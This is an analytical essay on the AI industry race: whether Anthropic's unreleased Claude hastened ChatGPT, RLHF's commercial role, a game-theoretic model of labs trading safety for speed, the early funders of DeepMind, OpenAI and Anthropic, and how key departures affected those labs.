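Some evidence supports the first step. The Atlantic reported that OpenAI's leaders heard in autumn 2022 that Anthropic was developing a chatbot, and told staff to launch one within weeks using an existing model. A participant in a separate discussion guessed, with about 30 per cent confidence, that someone at OpenAI had seen a demonstration of Claude and been impressed. Anthropic's decision to withhold Claude may therefore have failed to prevent the race, because OpenAI knew Claude existed.

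### Replies to the estimate

The estimate appeared under a post whose writer objected that releasing a product some months earlier does not necessarily bring powerful AI forward by as many months. Research would have continued without ChatGPT, the writer argued, and the labs that mattered most already had plenty of money and were working about as fast as they could. GPT-4 would have impressed investors just as much if ChatGPT had not come first. An early release also alerts politicians, which could slow AI down later.

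The two disagreed mainly about what attracts investment. If money starts to arrive when the public first notices AI, and then builds up year by year, an early launch makes everything after it happen sooner. But an early launch of an existing model changes little if investors respond to what the best models can do. The post took a position somewhere between these views.

A rough calculation gives a smaller figure than three to five months. ChatGPT came out three and a half months before GPT-4. If there was an even chance that Anthropic's chatbot prompted the early launch, the expected effect on the start of the public contest was

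$$0.5 \times 3.5 = 1.75 \text{ months}$$

If half of later progress depended on the money and people that the launch attracted, the effect on that progress was a little under one month. This estimate leaves out any pressure that Anthropic put on GPT-4 and the features that followed. For example, OpenAI offered a model that could read 128,000 tokens six months after Anthropic offered one that could read 100,000, though OpenAI would probably have raised its limit anyway. One to two months seems fair for the period up to the middle of 2023. An effect of five months would require Anthropic to have sped up GPT-4's release as well, but OpenAI released GPT-4 seven months after it finished training it, which suggests that it wasn't rushing.

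Another reply is that Google or Meta would have set the same pace. This is hard to believe about the period before ChatGPT, when Google kept LaMDA back and people found Meta's chatbot boring. It is much more convincing about the period afterwards. Google was responding to OpenAI and Microsoft, whose chatbot threatened its search business, and would have merged its laboratories with or without Anthropic. Meta gave researchers its LLaMA models in February 2023 and in July released a version that companies could use. By December Google had announced Gemini, which it presented as a match for GPT-4. OpenAI then had a rich competitor at about its own level, so Anthropic's absence would have eased the pressure on it less than before. For a similar reason, the post's writer, who in mid-2022 had been quite worried that a careful new lab would speed up AI development, was less worried once ChatGPT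 was out.

Anthropic also deserves some credit for the delay. It gave up at least eight months in which it might have had the most impressive chatbot on the market. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, co-wrote a 2023 paper that described this as a costly way of showing restraint and contrasted it with the launch of ChatGPT. But the delay worked only as long as other companies waited too.

### Whether RLHF made chatbots saleable sooner

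A language model that has only learned to predict text is awkward to use. If someone asks it a question, it may continue with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. RLHF trains it to answer. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. From many such choices, a second network learns to give each answer a score $r$, so that the chance of a person preferring answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

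$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

If $a$ scores two points more than $b$, people should prefer $a$ 88 per cent of the time. The chatbot then writes practice answers, and reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to raise their scores.

Christiano, then at OpenAI, led the 2017 research that developed this method, and Amodei and Tom Brown worked on it with him. They saw it as a step towards controlling advanced AI, but it also turned out to be commercially valuable. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers reported that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained partly with RLHF, to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. Applying the same method to the full-sized model took about 60 petaflop/s-days, less than 2 per cent of the compute used to train GPT-3.

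RLHF also made a release less risky. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT, it credited RLHF with "substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs". Meta had made BlenderBot inoffensive by having it avoid difficult subjects. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days because it invented facts. ChatGPT invented facts too, but it was polite and useful enough for people to forgive it. This is good evidence that RLHF, or something like it, helped OpenAI release a chatbot when it did.

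Christiano defended the research in January 2023. He thought RLHF mattered little to the companies' income at the time, because imitation, in which a model learns to copy good answers written by people, worked nearly as well. He argued that RLHF would matter more as models improved, but that by then other people would certainly have thought of it. He also argued that safety researchers were a small part of the field and were not trying to speed it up, so their accidental contribution to its progress should be small.

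Later results partly support him. In May 2023 researchers mostly from Meta fine-tuned a model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without RLHF. People judged its answers equal to or better than those of one of OpenAI's RLHF models 65 per cent of the time. The comparison is imperfect because Meta's underlying model was newer and had been trained on far more text. LaMDA could also converse fluently without reinforcement learning, and one Google engineer was so impressed that he publicly claimed it was conscious.

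Christiano's other argument concerned hardware overhang, which is existing computing power that could be used as soon as someone finds a method or becomes willing to spend the money. If chatbots had stayed clumsy for longer, people would have underestimated the models behind them while chips kept improving. Once somebody fixed the chatbots, progress would have been more sudden and harder to prepare for. Christiano guessed that reducing this danger had been worth more than all the extra direct safety research that slower progress would have allowed. The essay on Amodei's circle objects that using chips also creates demand for more of them. Microsoft built data centres for OpenAI, and Nvidia increased production to fill them, so using up one overhang may help create another.

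Anthropic counts RLHF as safety research because the company's later methods, including Constitutional AI, depended on it. That can be true even if RLHF also sped up sales. Without the 2017 research, a chatbot as useful as ChatGPT would probably have been delayed by no more than a year. The delay would probably have been shorter than that, because OpenAI could have trained its models to imitate human examples, and researchers had been training programs on people's preferences in simpler tasks for years before 2017. The effect on the underlying models was smaller still, since OpenAI and Google built GPT-3 and PaLM without RLHF.

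### The Chicago model of the race

All of these estimates depend on how companies respond to one more competitor. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this mathematically. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a disaster.

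A simplified version with invented numbers, rather than their own equations, shows how this works. Let firm $i$ spend a share $x_i$ of its resources on speed, and let $S$ be the sum of all the firms' shares. Its chance of coming first is $x_i/S$. If it does come first, the chance of disaster is $x_i/2$. Coming first safely is worth 1, and a disaster costs every firm 1, whoever caused it. The firm's expected payoff is

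$$u_i = \frac{x_i}{S}\left(1 - \frac{x_i}{2}\right) - \sum_j \frac{x_j}{S} \cdot \frac{x_j}{2}$$

The first term is its hope of winning safely, and the second is the risk of disaster from all the firms together. Each firm picks the share that is best for itself, given what the others are doing. If the same total resources are split between more firms, and two firms would take ten years, the results are as follows:

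| Firms | Share spent on speed | Chance of disaster | Years until AGI | Payoff of each firm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 10 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 50% | 25% | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 55% | 27% | 7.3 | −0.09 |

Extra firms raise the risk because a firm's own caution helps only if it wins. When the number of equal firms rises from two to four, each one's chance of winning falls from a half to a quarter, so each gains less from safety. A participant in a 2026 forum discussion similarly argued that a lab is 1.5 times as likely to win a race between two as a race between three, so it has more reason to care what its own AI does in the smaller race.

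With four firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI, but none would gain by leaving the race. A firm that dropped out would leave three others, each spending half its resources on speed, so it would still face a 25 per cent chance of disaster but have no chance of the prize. Its payoff would fall from −0.09 to −0.25. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find a similar critical number of firms, above which companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing". This could explain why heads of AI companies warn of catastrophe and ask for regulation while they spend billions on the technology.

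*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a different model and reaches a bleaker conclusion. If a rival is going to build AGI anyway, the possible loss from a shared disaster is the same whether one goes first or waits, so it deters no one, however large it is. In the Chicago model, by contrast, firms that race still spend something on safety because their own choices affect the risk.

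The Chicago result depends on several assumptions, and AI companies fit some of them better than others. It assumes that being first is enormously valuable. So far the companies have copied one another's advances within months, and Quartz compares the changing lead to musical chairs, though AGI might be different. The model also assumes that spending on safety doesn't speed up development, which doesn't fit RLHF, since it made ChatGPT both less harmful and more popular. And the main result about extra firms assumes that they share a fixed pool of resources. Anthropic drew new money into the field, and in the model more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms, because below the critical number, firms use the extra resources to become safer.

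The model offers some support for Anthropic's approach. University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that if one firm convincingly commits to going slowly, its competitors should slow down too. A public project that put safety first could have the same effect. Anthropic hoped to play this role as a private company, and delaying Claude's release was a sacrifice that might have made such a promise believable. But Anthropic didn't make the delay public. OpenAI seems to have learned that Anthropic had a chatbot without getting any assurance that Anthropic would hold it back, which in the model is a reason to hurry.

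### Anthropic and its rivals in 2026

Some early supporters believed that Anthropic would stay slightly behind the best models, so that it could study them without pushing its competitors to move faster. People close to the company disagree about whether it ever promised this. By 2026 it was among the leaders, and its rivals were watching it closely.

By June 2026 Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI was preparing to do the same. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*, Altman clashed with his finance chief, Sarah Friar, over whether OpenAI could be ready so soon. He reportedly told her to work it out or hire bankers and lawyers who could. Altman said publicly that he did not want to rush. The story relies on unnamed sources and is about a share sale, but the money raised pays for chips, so pressure to raise it quickly can lead a company to build faster.

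The two companies also compete over reputation. To Vima reports that Anthropic privately describes its brand as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and that it ran a Super Bowl advertisement attacking OpenAI's decision to put ads in its chatbot. Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which competitors copy a careful company's standards to keep their customers and staff. Such advertising could encourage that, but it could also simply win customers for Anthropic.

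One participant in the 2026 forum discussion had disapproved of Anthropic's founding but later came to think it was a good choice, because they trusted its leaders more than OpenAI's and thought the race would have gone on without it. Another replied that every extra lab makes the race harder to end, because governments or the companies themselves then have one more competitor to stop. Both could be right, since the first was judging who would win the race and the second whether anyone could stop it. But the argument that one more lab makes little difference was more plausible in 2022, when Anthropic had 50 people, than it is in 2026, now that Anthropic is one of the few labs the others are trying to beat.

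## The early funders of the labs

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all spent heavily for years before they had anything to sell, so each depended on a few people willing to fund research that might never make money. A funder's money was replaceable if another investor would have provided it on similar terms at about the same time. A lab that couldn't pay its staff next month couldn't have waited three years for another investor, and an investor who offered the money at once but demanded control would have produced a different lab.

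The effect of losing a funder also depends on the lab's savings. If its savings will last $s$ years and the expected wait for another funder is $m$ years, the formula for ideas that have to wait for computers applies, and losing a funder delays the lab by $m\,e^{-s/m}$ years on average. With an expected wait of one year, a lab with two years of savings is delayed by about seven weeks on average. A lab with no savings is delayed by the full year on average, and may close before it finds another funder.

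| Funder | Lab and date | Amount | What the funder received |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founders Fund (Peter Thiel) | DeepMind, 2010 | $2.3 million | Nearly half the company |
| Musk | DeepMind, about 2012 | Not published | A small stake |
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind, later rounds | Not published | About 1% and a seat on the board |
| Open Philanthropy | OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | A seat on the board |
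| Microsoft | OpenAI, 2019 | $1 billion | A capped share of profits, and OpenAI's custom for its cloud computing |
| Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Anthropic, 2021 | $124 million | Shares |
| FTX | Anthropic, 2022 | $500 million | About 8%, without votes |
| Amazon and Google | Anthropic, 2023 | $4 billion and $2 billion | Minority stakes, and Anthropic's custom for their cloud computing |

### Thiel's money and Yudkowsky's introduction

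In 2010 Hassabis and Legg went to the Singularity Summit, an annual conference for people who expected superintelligence. The institute that ran it had formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher who was already warning that such machines could be disastrous. According to Millicosm, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the conference, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places the meeting with Thiel at a cocktail party in his San Francisco town house. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the meeting. He knew Thiel loved chess and planned to use the game to get his attention.

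The introduction probably made little difference. Hassabis was already in Thiel's living room with something to say to him, and would most likely have found another way to start the conversation that evening. Yudkowsky mattered more for helping to create the conference, because in 2010 there were few other places where someone who wanted to build AGI could meet a rich man prepared to take the idea seriously. In February 2023 Altman posted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up AGI, partly by helping DeepMind find money when the subject was far outside the mainstream. Altman's point about DeepMind's money is fair, though it is hard to defend the claim that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else.

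Thiel's fund was much harder to replace than the introduction. The Breakdown's *Investor relations is shaping the future* quotes Mallaby as writing that "there was no other capital available". This is slightly too strong, because the angel investor David Gammon also put money in, and Hassabis later said he couldn't have got the company off the ground without him. The terms of Thiel's investment are better evidence of how scarce money was. The founders sold nearly half of their company for $2.3 million, which they would hardly have done if they'd had a second offer of that size. In a filing the following year, DeepMind (2011) listed 2.2 million shares for Hassabis and 1.8 million for a single Founders Fund partnership.

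Vicarious, DeepMind's nearest competitor, found investors at about the same time, but one of them was Founders Fund, which also backed DeepMind. Another was Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, so at least one other rich person was willing to back an AGI start-up. Backing three little-known founders in London would have been a bigger step for him.

The wait for another investor could not have lasted many years, because AlexNet changed the market at the end of 2012. According to Metz and colleagues, Baidu first offered Hinton and his two students $12 million for their new company. Google, Microsoft and DeepMind then joined Baidu in an auction, and the bids were still rising when Hinton stopped it at $44 million. After that, a team as good as DeepMind's could probably have raised a few million dollars from somebody. Thiel's investment therefore brought DeepMind forward by perhaps one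 to two years, assuming its founders would have kept trying without it.

By 2013, Thiel had become easier to replace. DeepMind was trying to raise $65 million that year, and Founders Fund withdrew a promised $10 million because Thiel thought AI had become too expensive and too fashionable. According to The Breakdown, Hassabis found another investor at the last moment, and the company nearly missed its payroll. Finding a replacement so quickly would have been very unlikely three years earlier.

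By the time Google bought DeepMind, Founders Fund owned 4,490,487 of the company's 16,406,358 shares, or 27 per cent, according to Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*. At $650 million for the company, that stake was worth about $178 million.

### Tallinn and Musk at DeepMind

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, held only a small stake in DeepMind, though people often name him alongside Thiel as the man who funded it. Correcting a forum writer, Tallinn said that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent, and he called the writer's account "moderately misleading". His share was worth about $6.5 million at the sale, and other investors in the same rounds could easily have covered it.

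Tallinn had more influence than 1 per cent would suggest. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) list him as a director until 24 January 2014, when he resigned along with the three founders. He was also funding research on the dangers of AI, so the board had a member who cared about them. But when the company was sold, he lost his seat and any influence that came with it.

Hassabis told Musk over lunch that a colony on Mars would protect humanity only if superintelligent machines didn't follow it there. Musk had not thought of this, and soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Like Tallinn's money, his could have come from someone else. However, the stake gave him a reason to feel robbed when Google bought the whole company, and Metz and colleagues list anger at losing DeepMind among his reasons for building his own lab. In August 2015 he hosted the first meeting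 of DeepMind's ethics board, which the founders had insisted on when they sold to Google. Four months later he was a co-chair of OpenAI. His small investment may have mattered most by helping to create DeepMind's competitor.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

Open Philanthropy is a foundation that mainly gives away the fortune of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In March 2017 it announced a grant to OpenAI of $10 million a year for three years. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board, where he and one other member were to oversee work on safety and governance.

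Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) gives a partnership with OpenAI as the main reason for the grant, rather than the extra research it would fund. The foundation thought that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that only studied the risks. It considered only OpenAI, DeepMind and possibly Vicarious suitable partners. OpenAI had first asked for money for safety research, and the foundation responded by proposing this larger grant.

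The foundation also disclosed that Karnofsky shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI and advised the foundation, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. So the foundation was partly relying on the judgement of friends when it called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us".

Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that if the money from Open Philanthropy's grant meant little to OpenAI, the lab must have wanted the foundation's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

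The grant can't have caused the founding of OpenAI, which had already been running for 15 months when it was made. Moskovitz puts the chance that OpenAI needed it to start at "effectively 0%". He thinks that without the grant, the lab would most likely have gone back to investors and set up its for-profit arm sooner, or its first donors would have given more. OpenAI spent about $28 million in 2017, so the grant covered roughly one year at that rate. If OpenAI had another year's money in hand, and the expected wait for another donor was six to twelve months, the expected delay from losing the grant would have been three and a half weeks to four and a half months.

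A critic on the same forum replied that research doesn't work so smoothly. He compared it to drawing balls from an urn, at $1 million a draw, with a 1 per cent chance each time of a result impressive enough to attract much larger investors. OpenAI raised about $130 million in donations altogether. By his numbers, its chance of at least one such result was

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 73\%$$

with the grant and $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ without it. A ten-point difference is substantial. But Moskovitz, who had watched several rounds of funding from the board of Vicarious, answered that investors there had not waited for a winning ball. They paid because they liked the story and saw smaller milestones along the way. This is a good answer about survival. It is a weaker one about speed, since a lab with less money runs fewer experiments.

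The benefits are harder to measure than the costs. Moskovitz says Karnofsky encouraged the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, and hopes that taking part slowed AI down. Someone else on the forum remembered an employee of the foundation saying that the seat had led to good changes, which she couldn't describe for legal reasons. Outsiders can't check this. Karnofsky gave up the seat in 2021 because Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had co-founded Anthropic. At least one critic thinks the real mistake was failing to keep the seat.

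The forum discussion *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs* quotes Karnofsky's later view. He accepted that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but called it "highly debatable" that OpenAI had been bad for the world, and thought another company in its place would probably have cared less about the risks. One participant considered the grant quite likely the foundation's best. He also guessed that people who shared the foundation's concerns had brought advanced AI forward by six months to three years by joining OpenAI, far more than the grant money had. He didn't think the grant was the reason most of them joined. But if it persuaded even a few, Hoffman was right to worry more about the endorsement than the money.

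Another participant cited OpenAI's July 2023 promise to spend 20 per cent of its compute on alignment (making AI do what people intend) as proof that the grant had succeeded. The promise covered only the compute OpenAI had secured by then. If its compute grew 4.2-fold a year, a rate mentioned in the reply, the promised amount would be about 0.06 per cent of its compute in 2027.

### Microsoft's billion

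OpenAI urgently needed money after Musk left in February 2018. According to Metz and colleagues, Altman ran into Nadella at a conference in Sun Valley, and Nadella told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, to arrange a deal. The encounter was lucky but hardly necessary, because Altman already knew Scott, and OpenAI board member Reid Hoffman had sold LinkedIn to Microsoft.

Microsoft had its own strong motive to fund OpenAI. In June 2019 Scott warned Nadella and Gates that Microsoft was several years behind its rivals in large-scale machine learning, according to an email later released in a competition case against Google. A month later Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which would spend much of the money on Microsoft's computers.

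According to Karen Hao's book, Gates was the last person at Microsoft to be won over. He wanted a model that could read books, grasp scientific ideas and answer questions about them, and he wasn't interested in a program that played Dota 2 or a robot hand that solved a Rubik's Cube. In April 2019 a few OpenAI researchers flew to Seattle and showed him an enlarged GPT-2, which could summarise documents and more or less answer questions. In her account, this persuaded him just enough for the deal to go through.

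Gates was easily persuaded to allow the deal. Metz and colleagues report that he still doubted language models could work after Microsoft had invested another $2 billion, and told Altman so over dinner. He changed his mind only in August 2022, when GPT-4 got 59 of 60 questions right on an advanced biology test. Microsoft was therefore willing to invest without his full support, and might have invested in 2019 even without the demonstration. The demonstration may have affected OpenAI more, because it gave people there a commercial reason to prefer language to games and robots.

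A billion dollars was far more than GPT-3 needed. At the speed assumed earlier for Nvidia's chips, training GPT-3 took about 2.9 million chip-hours, which is 12 days on the 10,000 chips Microsoft supplied or four months on 1,000 rented ones. Renting chips for the final training run would have cost about $4.4 million. A lab with $130 million in donations could have afforded that, though it would have had less room for mistakes. Microsoft's money therefore probably saved less than a year on GPT-3.

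GPT-4 was harder to fund. Altman has said that it cost more than $100 million, and only a few companies could have supplied both the money and the machines. OpenAI had been set up to oppose Google, so that left Amazon and perhaps one or two others. If two such companies each had a 30 per cent chance a year of agreeing, the expected wait would have been 1.7 years. OpenAI would still have been working on GPT-3 for part of that time.

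### Anthropic's investors

Tallinn led Anthropic's first round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, supported effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and counts AI among the gravest risks. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

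Other investors could probably have replaced the money from Anthropic's first round within months. GPT-3 had made its builders famous in the field, and ordinary investors were already funding similar companies. Cohere, which one of the transformer's eight inventors helped found, raised $40 million in September 2021. The terms would have been harder to match, because an ordinary investor might have asked for a board seat and an early product. That would have made it more difficult for Anthropic to keep Claude private in 2022.

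FTX's investment in Anthropic was the more unusual of the two, because few investors would have put half a billion dollars into a language-model company before ChatGPT. But Google invested about $300 million in Anthropic within a year, so FTX brought that scale of spending forward by nine months at most. FTX's collapse didn't affect control of Anthropic, because FTX's shares carried no votes. The bankruptcy administrators sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion.

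Amazon and Google meet all three conditions of the test. In September 2023 Amazon promised Anthropic up to $4 billion, and in October Google promised up to $2 billion. Both companies rented out computing power, wanted Anthropic as a customer, and wanted a stake in a rival to OpenAI. If either had refused, the other could have offered more.

### Survival, scale and a say in running the lab

Thiel and Gammon's money kept DeepMind in business, and Thiel's $2.3 million is the smallest published amount in the table. Google then bought the company and paid for its growth. Soon after the purchase, DeepMind was spending $260 million a year on staff, four times the total it had struggled to raise in 2013. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) describes the one advantage that OpenAI and Anthropic still lack as "a parent company that prints cash".

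Open Philanthropy was the only funder whose main aim was a say in how a lab was run. It supplied nearly a quarter of OpenAI's donations and got one board seat for about four years. Tallinn got a board seat at DeepMind with 1 per cent of the shares, while FTX, Google and Amazon got none at Anthropic after putting in hundreds of millions or billions. The amount of money a funder provided therefore had little to do with its formal influence, but did affect its informal influence. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board in 2019, but OpenAI couldn't train its models without Microsoft's computers. When the board dismissed Altman in 2023, pressure from large investors helped to bring him back.

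Taking a large investor's money could also drive people away. Metz and colleagues report that Amodei disliked the Microsoft deal because it made OpenAI more commercial, and that he and others left after failing to persuade the board to remove Altman. If they are right, Microsoft's $1 billion investment both strengthened OpenAI and helped create its main competitor.

### Whether worried people paid for the labs they feared

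The common charge that people who worry about AI started the labs they feared is true of some founders, but much less true of the early funders. Hassabis and Legg reached Thiel through Yudkowsky. Musk and Altman both spoke of AI as a threat to humanity, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety. Thiel had funded Yudkowsky's institute, but he backed DeepMind as a bet that most investors would have refused, and he later turned against the people who wanted to slow AI down. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is Someone Like This AI Doomer* quotes him as saying that the Antichrist of this century would be "someone like Greta or Eliezer".

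Suppose that funders motivated mainly by worry about AI had kept their money, but everything else had stayed the same. DeepMind would have gone ahead without Tallinn's 1 per cent and Musk's small stake. OpenAI would have lost a few months without Open Philanthropy's grant. Losing Musk's $38 million as well would have been more serious, but most of the delay estimated earlier came from losing his reputation with researchers. Only Anthropic relied on such funders for most of its early money, and it might have started several months later, on terms that gave investors more control.

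The usual reply to the charge is that rich technology investors would have entered within a few years anyway. The auction for Hinton's company supports this. Google, Microsoft and Baidu were bidding because of AlexNet, and Google Brain already existed, so large companies would have been paying for deep learning by the end of 2012 whatever Thiel had done two years earlier. The Breakdown objects that Google's purchase of DeepMind set off the investments that followed, which would mean they all began with the first small cheque, but the auction took place more than a year before that purchase.

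They were paying for better speech recognition and image search, though, while an investor in AGI had to believe in something stranger. Zuckerberg and Bezos both put money into Vicarious, so such investors were not limited to people who worried about AI. The reply is therefore convincing about the money that reached OpenAI and Anthropic, but less so about DeepMind in 2010, when many of the few people willing to discuss AGI seriously also feared it.

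Tallinn has since supported slowing AI development. In March 2023, while still an investor in Anthropic, he signed an open letter asking labs to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter came from an institute he had helped to found. Selling his shares in protest would have taken no money out of Anthropic, because the buyer would have paid him. Within seven months of the letter, Amazon and Google had also promised the company $6 billion.

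## What happened when key people left

OpenAI, Google and Meta have each lost people whom outsiders considered central to their AI research. If those people were hard to replace, their former employers should have slowed down or changed course. Resignations are a weaker test than the deaths that Azoulay studied, because most people who resign carry on working elsewhere. Another lab can then benefit from their work, and the field as a whole may even move faster.

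| Who left | When | What they had led | What the organisation did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei and colleagues, OpenAI | From December 2020 | GPT-3 and the scaling laws | ChatGPT (November 2022), GPT-4 (March 2023) |
| Noam Shazeer, Google | 2021 | Large language models and chatbots | PaLM (April 2022), Bard (March 2023) |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | November 2023, for five days | The company | Reinstated him; GPT-4o (May 2024) |
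| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | Research, as chief scientist | o1 (late 2024), GPT-5 (August 2025) |
| Yann LeCun, Meta | End of 2025 | Meta's AI research laboratory, then chief AI scientist | Muse Spark (April 2026) |

### OpenAI without Anthropic's founders

According to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk*, seven former OpenAI leaders founded Anthropic. They included Amodei, Kaplan and Brown, three of the main people behind GPT-3, while Radford and Sutskever stayed at OpenAI.

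OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about 20 months after Amodei resigned. The research institute Epoch AI combines more than 50 tests of AI models into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4 led this index for 352 days, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, so the people who left OpenAI took about three years to pass their old lab.

The departures may still have slowed OpenAI somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train OpenAI's largest model grew about 50-fold a year from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but only about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. However, GPT-4 cost many times more to train than GPT-3, so growth would probably have slowed whoever was in charge. Release dates don't show whether the departures caused a delay either, because the gaps between OpenAI's four main GPT models varied so much (8, 15 and 34 months) that a six-month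 delay wouldn't stand out.

OpenAI also kept much of the departing staff's knowledge. It said it had rebuilt its training software in the two years before GPT-4, so it wasn't just running their old code. But it used Kaplan and McCandlish's method to predict GPT-4's loss from much smaller models. Losing Kaplan in 2021 therefore hurt OpenAI less than never having hired him would have.

### Altman's five days

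On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman. Brockman resigned, and Microsoft offered to hire both men and their colleagues into a new subsidiary. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, signed a petition threatening to follow them. Altman had his job back within five days.

Sutskever explained his change of mind on 11 May 2026, at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed," he testified, according to Observer. Business Standard's *Gathered proof of Altman's dishonesty for a year* reports that he had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year before voting to do so, and had written a 52-page document on Altman's conduct. He also confirmed that, after the dismissal, the remaining board members discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership.

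Sutskever's shares in OpenAI were worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he had a reason to say he changed his position to save the company. But his account fits what he did at the time.

The petition shows that removing Altman seriously harmed OpenAI, but not that his abilities were irreplaceable. The staff had other reasons to sign. They were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have ruined the sale. Signing also became safer as more colleagues did it, especially once Microsoft had offered them jobs.

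If nearly all of OpenAI's staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have kept using Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft already had a licence to use OpenAI's models. The move might have delayed their work by three to six months. It would have had a much larger effect on who controlled that work, because OpenAI's nonprofit board would have lost nearly everyone it was supposed to oversee. Under the plan to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, Anthropic's leaders would have returned to run the lab they had left, and there would have been one fewer lab competing to develop AI.

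Two academics quoted by the Los Angeles Times drew different lessons from the trial. Sarah Kreps of Cornell said it was a reminder of how much AI's future depends on "a remarkably small group of powerful tech figures". Carl Tobias, a law professor at the University of Richmond, said that "AI is likely to come forward and continue even if it isn't OpenAI". The events of November 2023 support both views if Kreps's is read as a claim about who controls the technology and Tobias's as a claim about when it arrives.

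### OpenAI after Sutskever

Musk has called Sutskever's recruitment in 2015 "the linchpin" of OpenAI's success, according to Observer. Sutskever left in May 2024. Anthropic took first place on Epoch AI's index in June, but OpenAI regained it in September with o1-mini, one of its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The larger o1 replaced o1-mini in December, and the two models kept OpenAI in the lead for 194 days. GPT-4 had scored 126 on the index, o1 scored 143, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

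Some of OpenAI's progress after Sutskever left was still his work. OpenAI named him among the foundational contributors to o1, which it announced four months after his departure. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded him as chief scientist, had worked with him for years. It is harder to give Sutskever much credit for GPT-5, which came out 15 months after he left.

Within days of his departure, OpenAI broke up the team he had co-led, which worked on controlling superintelligence. The release dates of OpenAI's models don't show that change.

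OpenAI lost at least 11 more executives and project leaders between April and July 2026, according to a Chinese report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026). They included the heads of safety systems, video generation and AI for science, and three leaders of its Stargate data-centre project who went to Meta. OpenAI had already closed or cut back its work on video, science and hardware to concentrate on business customers, so the heads of some of those projects probably left because their work was ending. That makes them look more replaceable than they were, because OpenAI no longer wanted the work they did.

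OpenAI often had a successor ready. When Sachin Katti, its head of computing, announced that he would leave in November, his colleague Uday Ruddarraju took over the job, as India TV's *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* reports. This shows that OpenAI could fill the post, but not how well it did so.

Aleksander Madry once led Preparedness, the team that tests OpenAI's models for catastrophic risks. He left the company in May 2026, and Pachocki later asked him to return to advise on the pace of AI and its consequences, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). While he was away, OpenAI gave its Astra model the highest cyber risk rating under its Preparedness rules. The rules therefore worked without him, but Pachocki said he valued Madry's judgement, and OpenAI evidently wanted it when deciding what to do next.

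### Google and Noam Shazeer

Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 because it wouldn't release a chatbot he had developed, according to Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*. He founded Character.AI with his colleague Daniel De Freitas.

Google went on building larger models. In December 2021 it published GLaM, which, like Shazeer's 2017 network, used only some of its weights for each word. PaLM followed four months later, and its paper still listed Shazeer as an author. His absence probably didn't delay Bard either, since the obstacle was the caution of Google's managers, which he had failed to overcome while he was there.

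In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion to license Character.AI's technology and bring back Shazeer, De Freitas and part of their team. The Wall Street Journal reported that getting Shazeer back was a key motive. He became one of three leaders of Gemini, Google's main series of models.

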